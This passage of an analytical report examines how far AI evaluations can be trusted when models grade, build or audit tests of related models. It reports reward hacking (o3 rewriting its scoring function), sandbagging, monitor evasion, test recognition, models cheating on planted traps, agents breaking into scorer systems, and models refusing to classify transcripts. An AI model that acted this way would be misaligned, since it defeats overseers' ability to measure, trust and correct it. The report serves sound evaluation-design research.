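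Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number was only 2.67. All four tests also use two or three fixed options, and Kohli acknowledges that the correlation may differ when models grade open-ended work.

### What each remedy repairs

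Blinding removes the effect of labels and takes almost no effort. It works less well against self-preference, because a grader may recognise its own style. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, note that leading models can tell their own answers from others' without any label. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias. But when they paraphrased the answers to remove all stylistic clues, the bias could return, so it doesn't depend on wording alone.

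Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite all the answers in one style. In one pair of Llama models, this lowered the smaller model's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In an exam, however, the third model might correct a mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the candidate would get a mark for the correction. The examiner therefore has to check that the rewriting didn't change the content.

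Having graders judge each criterion separately can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four biased graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, whereas asking the graders to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably reduce it.

A mixed panel dilutes family preference. In Awuni and colleagues' data, Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, so a panel of all four would give them 56.3%, reducing Qwen's advantage from 7.6 points to 1.9. Most of the remaining advantage cancels out if every candidate has one relative on the panel, but not if only one candidate does. When one grader shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel, though some of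 these changes came from other differences between graders, such as position bias.

Koyama and colleagues also report that a combination of several image models showed less bias than single graders. But Kohli's results show that graders on a panel can make the same mistakes even when the panel favours no candidate. Mixing model families therefore reduces family preference much more than it reduces shared mistakes.

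Only reference marks from qualified people or a mechanical check can reveal all four problems, and Fiedler's results showed that these marks have to cover each candidate separately. An examiner needs roughly 100 wrong answers from each candidate to tell reliably that a grader rejects 80% of A's but 90% of B's. Since the candidates get about 70% right, experts would have to mark some 330 to 360 answers per candidate to show that the grader is lenient with A. Confirming that B is really 2 points better would take about 4,100 answers from each candidate if the examiner used expert marks alone and gave the candidates different questions. Marking both candidates on the same questions could reduce that number considerably.

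## When the tested model helps build the test and interpret the results

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped with its own testing. Staff used the model extensively, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

Anthropic itself says that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software that is supposed to measure it. The company thinks this wasn't a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. It expects the problem to grow, because hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In February, it said it was still developing mitigations.

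### The circularity objection

The second of these reasons is open to an objection, which runs as follows.

1. Anthropic considers the risk of tampering small partly because it found no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6.
2. It looked for such signs by running evaluations and studying the results.
3. Opus 4.6 helped to debug evaluation software and analyse results.
4. A model with dangerous goals and enough skill could have used this access to hide the signs.
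5. The evaluations could therefore come out clean either because the model was harmless or because it had tampered with them.
6. So a clean result can't, on its own, show that the model didn't tamper.

Step 3 may not be enough to support the objection. Anthropic doesn't specify in this disclosure which evaluations Opus 4.6 worked on, and it describes the software at risk as measuring the model's capabilities. If people alone maintained the tests for harmful goals and analysed the results, those tests would not be circular.

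Even if relying on the tested model makes an evaluation circular, the result may keep some of its value as evidence. Suppose that before testing there is a 1% chance that a model has harmful goals, and that an evaluation the model can't tamper with would catch 80% of harmful models and never flag a harmless one. A clean result would then lower the chance to about 0.2% (0.002/0.992). If half of all harmful models could tamper with the evaluation and pass, a clean result would lower it only to about 0.6%. If all of them could, it would stay at 1%.

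Nobody knows the real share. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors, so assuming the share is close to zero would be unwise.

### Evidence from outside the circle

Anthropic can reply that it relies on more than Opus 4.6's own test results, starting with evidence about its training methods. If earlier models with similar training showed no dangerous goals in tests they hadn't helped to run, that is some reason to expect the same of Opus 4.6. This inference gets weaker whenever Anthropic changes its training, and as more of the earlier models turn out to have worked on their own tests. Anthropic doesn't say how unlikely it considers such goals to be.

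Outside testing is a better safeguard. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Opus 4.6 on its own private puzzles, Vals AI tested it on financial research, and Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval. Any changes Opus 4.6 made to Anthropic's harness would not have affected the 69% that ARC Prize reported on ARC-AGI-2. A model trying to appear weak would have had to deceive these testers too.

High scores on puzzles, however, are poor evidence about hidden goals. The UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs contributed to the alignment assessment, the part of the system card that looks for harmful goals and behaviour, but Anthropic ran all the evaluations in-house except where it mentions external testers. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for capabilities but less convincing for goals.

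Some of the internal evidence came from people. Anthropic has a threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It could easily have ruled this out if Opus 4.6 had scored low on a set of benchmark tasks. The model scored too high, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the whole job. A separate team then criticised the capability report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. These people work for the developer, and some of what they read may have come from analysis by Opus 4.6. But a faulty harness couldn't have changed their own experience of working with the model.

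When the tested model repairs the test software, the examiner can score the model's recorded answers with both the old and new versions and have a person explain every mark that changes. This check would expose accidental and deliberate errors equally well. It wouldn't detect a change in how the software presents the questions, because that would alter the answers themselves, and the check reuses recorded ones.

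### Claude models in later assessments

Related models did much of the alignment assessment reported in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). In the broadest test, an automated audit, an investigator model invents a situation, plays the user, and often makes up the results of the tested model's actions, to see whether the tested model will misbehave. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.8 went through 2,600 sessions and Opus 5 through about 3,200, starting from scenarios written largely by hand.

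| Work | For Opus 4.8 | For Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the candidate | Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 | A Mythos model and a version of Opus 4.8 |
| Scoring the sessions | The same two models | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Summarising training transcripts | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| Reviewing the draft assessment | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

Mythos is a more capable line of Claude models. The versions of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that asked questions were "helpful-only", which means they lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, so they could press the candidate harder.

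Using two investigators guards against the peculiarities of either. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the two generally agreed, and that switching between them would never have reversed a significant difference between two candidates. This is good evidence that the comparisons don't depend on which Claude model asked the questions. But it is only weak evidence against errors that all Claude models share, and in Kohli's panel even models from different developers made many of the same mistakes.

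Mythos 5 judged Opus 5 and was also one of the models in the comparison. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better aligned than Mythos 5 on most measures, so the judge's preference for itself can't explain that result. The judge might still overlook some kind of deception in both models. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models. This is sensible because a judge that is equally lenient with every model distorts comparisons much less than it distorts claims about how often a model misbehaves.

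The same difficulty affects the review of training records. A model produces far more transcripts than people can read during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8 and rate how surprising or worrying each summary was. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. The review found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model tried to guess what would please a grader, even where this differed from the task's purpose.

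For Opus 5, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to summarise about one and a half million episodes. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined noteworthy claims directly. The human review helps catch false accusations, but if a summary leaves out misconduct, the person has no claim to examine.

### A model reviews the published assessment

Mythos Preview reviewed the alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 before publication. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, where staff had discussed most of the work, and asked it to look for misrepresentations and important omissions. Anthropic printed both its instructions to the model and the review.

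Mythos Preview's review described the draft as "broadly accurate and candid" and identified no false statements. It criticized the draft for playing down the effects of the model's speculation about graders, although no evaluation had specifically tested whether the model games its training. The review also suggested connecting two sets of findings about the model stopping work early, and asked staff to confirm that one claim applied to the released version. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming.

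The review of Opus 5 had more practical effect. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them. It also wrote that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. According to the published review, Anthropic revised the draft in response.

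Both reviewers, however, compared the draft with what staff already knew. That can expose a gap between the company's private and public accounts, which outsiders would find very hard to detect, but not a problem that staff had missed or that an earlier model had left out of its summaries. The instructions also barred the published review from including commercially sensitive information or details that could help people misuse the model.

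Anthropic also had to keep the reviewing model from relying on earlier reviews. In the first run of the Opus 4.8 review, Mythos Preview found the discussion of a similar review for Opus 4.7 and produced something very close to it. Anthropic then asked it not to read or rely on such discussions, and repeated the request for the Opus 5 review.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "led" at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If the same rater applied the same standard to both months, its false positives in February must have been under about 1% of the work, since they would have counted towards the total. A constant rate of false positives therefore can't explain the rise. A change of rater could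 explain it, and so could work becoming harder to classify. People could test this by rating a random sample of projects from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

OpenAI has disclosed a similar overlap on a smaller scale. GPT-5 was tested on GDPval and was also the basis of the benchmark's automated grader. But the published comparison of the grader with human experts lets readers judge it without relying on another model.

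### Questions that a model wrote

A model can also shape an exam before any software runs, by writing the questions. For their synthetic office tasks, Wan and colleagues relied on a second model to check the first. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) also used one model to write questions and another to check them, but human experts then examined a sample. The resulting benchmark has 1,854 multiple-choice questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance.

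Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions from textbook chapters that experts had selected. It first listed a chapter's main ideas and how they depend on each other. It then built a step-by-step solution, and only afterwards wrote a question that the solution answers. In an invented finance example, the first step might be that $1,000 due in one year is worth $952 today if investors require a 5% return. The second might be that a bond promising this payment costs $980. The conclusion is that the bond is too expensive, and the question is whether an investor should buy it.

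Claude Opus 4.6 checked each step, the answer and the wrong options against the chapter, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The two models then repaired the questions over several rounds, with Gemini supplying missing information, shortening the text and removing references to the book. A question that failed the final check went back to Gemini with an explanation until it passed or reached a limit on attempts. Software then removed questions that were too similar to others from the same chapter.

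Experts solved a random sample of 202 questions and found three with wrong answer keys, all among the 100 on machine learning. Islam and colleagues compare this 1.5% error rate with reported rates of 6.5% for MMLU and 5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The interval for the 1.5% is about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the overall rate does seem lower than either. For machine learning alone, the interval is 0.6% to 8.5%, which is too wide to support the same conclusion.

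The experts also checked 88 questions on which Gemini or Claude had been marked wrong, and found that the answer key was wrong for two of them. Checking only the questions that strong models fail misses any wrong key that matches the models' own answers. That risk was greater here because the same two models had written and checked the questions. The random sample is therefore better evidence.

Writing the questions cost $515, or about 28 cents each. The experts spent 118 hours checking their samples, roughly 24 minutes per question, and would have needed about 740 hours to check the whole set. At the $47 an hour used earlier to price work on GDPval, checking the samples alone would cost about $5,500, so people's time is the main expense, as it is in grading.

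Islam and colleagues then tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini often got its own questions wrong. The best of the 12 models missed 28% of the machine-learning questions, 32% of those on corporate finance and 50% of those on personal finance, so Gemini must have missed at least that many. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 also showed little sign of having memorised the questions. When the researchers hid a wrong option and asked for its exact wording, all three succeeded far less often than on older tests.

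Claude may still have gained a smaller advantage by rejecting or altering sound questions that it misunderstood, since this would remove some questions it was likely to get wrong. Islam and colleagues describe Gemini and Claude as the two strongest models they tested, which could be due to real ability or to the models' part in making the exam.

Separating the two would require each model to write its own set of questions. Suppose models A and B each write an exam, and both models take both exams.

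| | A's questions | B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 66% |
| Model B | 64% | 68% |

A leads by 6 points on its own questions and trails by 2 on B's. If each model gets the same bonus on questions it wrote, A's true lead is the average of the two results, 2 points, and the bonus is 4. An exam written only by A would have made its lead look three times as large. The calculation works even if one set of questions is harder, because both models take both sets.

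### Models as readers of test records

An agent that works for hours leaves a record much longer than an exam paper. In August 2026 METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face during a test. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of fragments long, and about 1.2 million pieces of files from a message board the agents had used.

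If the average transcript had a million fragments, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents and spent about $400,000 running them. It also depended on OpenAI for capacity. The investigators repeatedly asked the company to raise their limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million fragments a minute.

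METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also thought that the agents' biases had probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and that its methods would not have withstood deliberate deception by the agents.

To measure how well models do this kind of reading, Hall and Thompson used MALT, a collection of transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour by AI agents on programming and research tasks. Some transcripts show reward hacking, or cheating to get a better score. In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving a programming problem but changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor model recognised this as cheating. Other transcripts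 show sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested a year earlier, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to classify the transcripts. The researchers suspected that different instructions would have prevented the refusals, but kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

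At a 5% false-alarm rate on innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not apply to real cases, because researchers typically produced the sandbagging transcripts by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

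The practical value of these rates depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) are bad. It catches 80 of the bad ones but also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about 14% of its 575 flags are right.

| Share of bad transcripts | Bad ones caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
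| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The last row matches the share of training episodes in which Anthropic found Opus 4.8 speculating about how to satisfy graders. Anthropic's summarising tools may have made far fewer false alarms than these auditors. If they didn't, nearly every flag would have been wrong, and the reported share would depend on how carefully the researchers checked the flags against the transcripts.

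People can read the 575 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms, but finding the bad transcripts the auditor missed is harder. In the 1% example, 20 of them are among the 9,425 unflagged ones, so a person would have to read about 470 at random to find one.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't yet suitable when nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second conclusion needs qualifying for rare behaviour. In the 1% example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, nearly six times the true share. Correcting for the grader's known error rates gives the right figure, (0.0575 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.01. But if the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts is really 6% rather than 5%, the same correction gives 2.3%, more than twice the true share. When 20% of transcripts are bad, the same mistake gives 21%, a much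 smaller relative error. Auditors can therefore estimate common misbehaviour fairly well, but for rare misbehaviour they need reference marks from the same set of transcripts.

### Honest error, shared blind spots and deliberate distortion

A model that helps assess a related model can make ordinary mistakes, miss what the tested model also misses, or mislead people on purpose. The evidence for these three problems differs a great deal.

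Ordinary mistakes are well documented. Hall and Thompson's auditors missed about a fifth of the sandbagging, and Islam and colleagues found wrong keys that had passed every automated check. Such mistakes are especially dangerous when a model summarises its own or another model's work, because a reader may not see the underlying record. Anthropic found cases in Opus 5's training transcripts where the model claimed to have checked something but its reasoning contained no check. A person can find these errors by rerunning the calculation or reading the transcript, and doing this for a random sample shows how common they are.

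The evidence on shared blind spots comes mostly from graders, whose errors overlap heavily. There is much less evidence for models that read long transcripts. METR saw an OpenAI model accept the viewpoint of OpenAI's agents, but a Claude or Gemini model might have accepted it just as readily, so this doesn't show that having the same developer was the cause. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. They could have auditors from several developers read the same transcripts and check each auditor's misses against human labels, much as Awuni and colleagues did for family preference.

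Shared errors also make a second auditor less useful. Suppose a second auditor confirms 64 of the 80 correct flags in the example above. If its false alarms are unrelated to the first auditor's, it will also confirm about 25 of the 495 wrong ones, and 72% of the flags that both raise will be right. If it repeats half of the first auditor's false alarms, only 21% will be right.

There is evidence that a model helping to run these assessments had the ability and opportunity to distort them deliberately, but no documented case of one doing so. Opus 4.6 could hide side tasks from monitors better than earlier models, and it had access to the software that tested it. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5's internal use found no sandbagging, malicious action or long-term strategic deception, though this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught them.

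Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 also leaves out models that might tamper with a test without having dangerous, coherent goals. A task that rewarded a high score was enough to lead o3 to rewrite its scoring function. Anthropic's training review of Opus 5 likewise found instances of the model editing or deleting tests and checks to pass. A model that has to get a broken harness running by the evening could remove an inconvenient check just to finish the task, without planning to deceive anyone about its abilities. Comparing marks before and after the repair would catch this if the missing check had affected any of the recorded answers.

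Examiners can measure honest error and shared blind spots by planting transcripts with known misconduct among those an assessor reads and counting how many of the planted ones it reports. The method is much less reliable against an assessor that means to deceive. If it can recognise the planted transcripts, it can report them all and omit any misconduct in the rest.

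## When the candidate recognises the test or interferes with its scoring

Nearly every use of a test result assumes that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour outside it. This assumption fails if a candidate recognises an exam and behaves well only there, or if an assessor recognises planted transcripts and reports only those.

A candidate may notice that the question about the patient on warfarin reads like an exam question and still answer just as it would answer a doctor. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not the model mentions it. Another candidate may reason about the grader and order a clotting test because the marking guide probably has a mark for it. A candidate may also find the answer key and copy it, which requires no thought about tests or graders.

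Knowing that it is being tested does little harm to the validity of a model's score on a knowledge exam. Human candidates know they are being tested too, and a model that tries its hardest as a result still has to know the answers. The exception is a model with a reason to do badly, for instance because a high score on a test of dangerous skills would lead to restrictions. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable, because if a model refuses to help with fraud only when it suspects a test, its refusals don't predict what it will do for customers.

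### Broken rules and defeated intentions

In a post that the US agency NIST published in late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discuss what counts as cheating by a model. A model can break a rule stated in the task, or it can get the mark in a way the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not a rule forbids it. They argue that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement's validity.

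A score is valid if it is good evidence of the ability being tested, whether or not the candidate broke a rule. Suppose the instructions for a medical exam don't mention the internet, and a candidate finds the published answers there. It has broken no rule, but its score no longer shows medical knowledge. If another candidate ignores an instruction to keep its answers under 100 words, its score is still good evidence of what it knows. An employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised also needs to know whether it understood that it was doing something wrong, but an examiner can't use the first candidate's score either way.

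Unintended solutions also make comparisons unfair to candidates that attempt the task as intended. On Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, NIST lists three cases of GPT-5 using a solution it had found online and one of o3 doing so. It found none for the other models, which included several from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### What Claude Opus 4.8 can recognise

According to Anthropic's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to distinguish the institute's evaluations from records of real use, and the model did so reliably. It was right 79% of the time when distinguishing real records from artificial versions of the same tasks, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

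An accuracy of 79% is too low for simple concealment. If a model misbehaved whenever it thought a situation was real, and it mistook 21% of tests for real use, it would misbehave in at least one of 20 tests with a probability of 1 − 0.79²⁰, or 99%, assuming its mistakes were independent. But a more careful model could misbehave only when it was nearly certain that a situation was real, so an occasional mistake about a realistic test wouldn't expose it.

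The model said it might be in a test much less often than it could recognise one when asked. It did so in 26.3% of cases on AISI's test for spontaneous sabotage of safety research, and in 1.2% on a test in which it had to continue sabotage that someone else had begun. A model that can recognise a test may not use that ability, so neither figure shows how often it privately suspected a test.

Anthropic also had Opus 4.8 judge simulated sessions from its automated audit. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished these from 89 real sessions of staff using the model for programming, but had more trouble with audits that continued a real session on a working computer system. Anthropic found the first result concerning because it had put unusual effort into making the simulations realistic. It attributes the result to subtle clues in text that models write, and notes that a malicious model could easily pretend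 not to see the difference.

### Thoughts about the grader

Some early versions of Opus 4.8 reasoned about a grader during training when nothing in the task mentioned one. In one case, a user asked the model to put a post into a business's scheduling software. The model ticked off a list of features that "the grader" would probably check. Anthropic worries that a model that thinks like this may care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. Anthropic didn't see clear cases of this written reasoning in the final model, which also made misleading claims about its work less often than its predecessors did.

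A model's written reasoning may show only part of its thinking about tests and scoring. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each. One tool translated the activity into short descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether these were about a grader or marking guide. It found such descriptions in about 5% of episodes, even though the task hadn't mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

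The review of training transcripts put written attempts to please a grader at only about 0.1%. Thinking about a grader isn't the same as trying to exploit one, so this doesn't mean that 98% of such reasoning is hidden. Signs of exploitation appeared in 0.5% of the sampled episodes, including many whose instructions mentioned grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the new method to give precise rates, and the 5% figure could be too low because the sample covered a small part of each episode. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's silence about graders as evidence that it isn't thinking about them.

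### Suppressing the signs of awareness

If awareness of being tested makes Opus 4.8 behave better in tests, removing that awareness should make it behave worse. Anthropic checked this by recording the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI in a simulated test conversation and another describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, a list of numbers associated with the idea of a test. The researchers then pushed the model's activity away from three such directions while the model went through 200 audit scenarios.

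The model then mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. It cooperated more with misuse, deceived users more and left out more important facts. Often it identified a problem in its reasoning, then went ahead anyway or didn't mention the problem in its answer. Rare behaviours such as self-preservation stayed rare.

Changing a model's internal activity can also damage the model. As a control, Anthropic used directions from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These also made the model behave worse and mention tests less, usually by a smaller amount than the real directions, though one control direction reduced mentions of tests about as much.

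The effect of awareness is therefore at most the difference between the results with the test-related directions and those with the controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score for bad behaviour is 1.5 normally, 1.9 with a control direction and 2.2 with a test-related one. Only 0.3 of the 0.7-point rise could be due to lost awareness. Even this assumes that both directions damage the model equally, but in the experiment the quality of its output fell by different amounts, most sharply with the direction for monitoring. A confused model might leave out important facts whether or not it recognised the test. Anthropic concludes tentatively that awareness may make Opus 4.8 modestly more honest and thorough in tests, and the controls don't support a stronger claim.

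### Three scores from the same attempts

When a candidate gets marks without doing the task, the examiner must decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. The tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. To find the horizon h, METR fits a curve of the form

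P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The table shows METR's three estimates. The middle column gives an invented example in which a model attempts a long task ten times. It passes honestly twice, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating five times.

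| Cheating counts as | Time horizon (95% interval) | Success rate in the example | Question that the rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 2 of 10, or 20% | How often does the model do the task as intended? |
| No attempt | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 2 of 5, or 40% | How often does it succeed when it doesn't cheat? |
| Success | Over 270 hours | 7 of 10, or 70% | How often does it get a pass by any means? |

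METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits somebody who wants to know how much legitimate work the model delivers but can understate the model's ability. If the model in the example had worked honestly in all ten attempts, it would have succeeded between two and seven times. Discarding the cheating attempts gives a fair estimate of that ability only if the model cheats at random, and a model has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't do. When METR discarded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

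The highest estimate also shows how sensitive the curve is to the pass rate on the longest tasks. If β is 0.6 and those tasks take eight hours, a model that passes 60% of them has a horizon of about 16 hours. A model that passes 90% has a horizon of about 310 hours, which is nearly 40 times the length of any task in the test. All three rules also depend on detecting the cheating, since each counts an undetected case as a success.

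METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Whether it looks exceptional therefore depends only on the scoring rule.

A different design can make the choice easier. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), candidates design AI experiments and can submit many solutions in one run. If people confirm that a candidate cheated on its official submission, it is scored on whichever of its other submissions did best on practice data. The candidate keeps credit for its honest work but gets none for cheating. This would work for METR's tasks only if there were a legitimate submission to fall back on.

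### How often models cheat when they have the chance

METR came across cheating by accident, but *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tries to provoke it. Each task establishes that the user expects honest work, for instance because an interviewer wants to assess the candidate's writing. The candidate's working environment also contains a clue that leads to forbidden help, such as another applicant's answer. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it to the help does, even if the candidate never uses what it finds.

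Across ten categories of work, the average cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. (One category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions, so the average isn't purely a rate of cheating.) A model's rate could differ greatly between categories. For example, GPT-6 Sol cheated in every writing task but in none of the software tasks.

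Four of the models also did the tasks with a short reminder added to the instructions.

| Model | No reminder | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |

An examiner should add such a reminder, but the lower rates may not carry over to ordinary work, where few users think to add one. Phan and colleagues argue that the model can also infer from an explicit ban that somebody is checking. Other details matter as much. When they repeated another researcher's chess test, GPT-6 Astra used a forbidden chess program in 90% of games. After they changed one sentence to stop asking the model to beat the best chess programs in the world, the rate fell to 15%. Muse Spark's average rate across nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when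 it ran in a general harness instead of its developer's own.

The rates don't measure how often models would cheat in a normal exam, because honest work can never succeed in several of the tasks. The checker for a puzzle about counting pieces rejects the true number, and the drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. The candidate doesn't know this, so its behaviour still shows what it does when honest effort keeps failing. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses software tests that visibly contradict the written instructions. A model that passes must have violated the instructions, which makes cheating easy to detect, but it might also have thought the test was broken and needed repair. CheatBench rules out that explanation by hiding its traps.

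Candidates that suspected a test of their honesty often cheated anyway. They cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they voiced this suspicion and in 62.3% of the others. The difference doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, because finding the planted clue gives a candidate both more reason to suspect a trap and more opportunity to cheat.

Low cheating rates are also hard to interpret. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer ones, partly because they found fewer of the clues. Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they planted.

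### When the candidate can reach the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and later said that the pursuit of a higher score had contributed to the break-in. METR investigated, using AI agents for most of the reading, and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

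A mechanical check can supply reference marks only if the candidate can't influence it. Keeping the scorer on a different computer isn't enough when the candidate is good at breaking into computers, and an intrusion casts doubt on every mark from the same run, including marks for honest work. In a similar case at AISI, a model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, as CyberScoop reported in its coverage of a July report. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI found no damage.

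AISI also advises against relying on a model's assurance that it didn't cheat, and recommends combining manual review with a monitoring model, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026). In a CheatBench case that supports this advice, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the colleague's file in its next action.

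### Adjusting a model until it passes

A pass can also lose its value even if the candidate is honest. Developers test many versions of a model during training, and when a version fails, they usually change the training and test again. The version they release has passed, but it would have passed whether they had removed the fault or only its symptoms in the test.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 models have a serious fault, and that a test catches 80 of them and never flags a sound model. If developers scrapped every model that failed, 20 faulty ones would remain among 9,920, or about 0.2%. Now suppose they adjust the 80 instead. Each adjustment has a 10% chance of repairing the fault and a 5% chance of teaching the model to pass with the fault intact. Otherwise the model fails again and they make another adjustment. If r is the chance of a repair and d the chance of a disguise, the share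 of failing models that eventually pass in disguise is

d/(r + d).

In this example, a third of the 80 faulty models that failed at first, or about 27, have their faults disguised rather than repaired. With the 20 that passed at once, 47 of the 10,000 released models are faulty, more than twice as many as before. If disguising a fault were three times as easy as repairing it, 80 of the released models would be faulty, and passing the test would lower the risk of a fault only from 1% to 0.8%.

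Nobody knows r and d for real training, and they depend on how developers respond to a failure. Training a model on the failed test makes a disguise likely, while removing the training data that caused the failure makes a repair likely. Anthropic reports that its alignment tests for Opus 4.8 didn't share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training, which should keep d low.

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning is especially risky because it can teach the model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, gives a related warning in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors. Technical errors exposed Opus 4.8's written reasoning to such pressure in about 0.1% of training episodes. Anthropic then tested how well the model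 could control that reasoning, for instance by avoiding a given word. It did worse than most earlier Claude models, which is some reassurance that it can't easily hide its thoughts.

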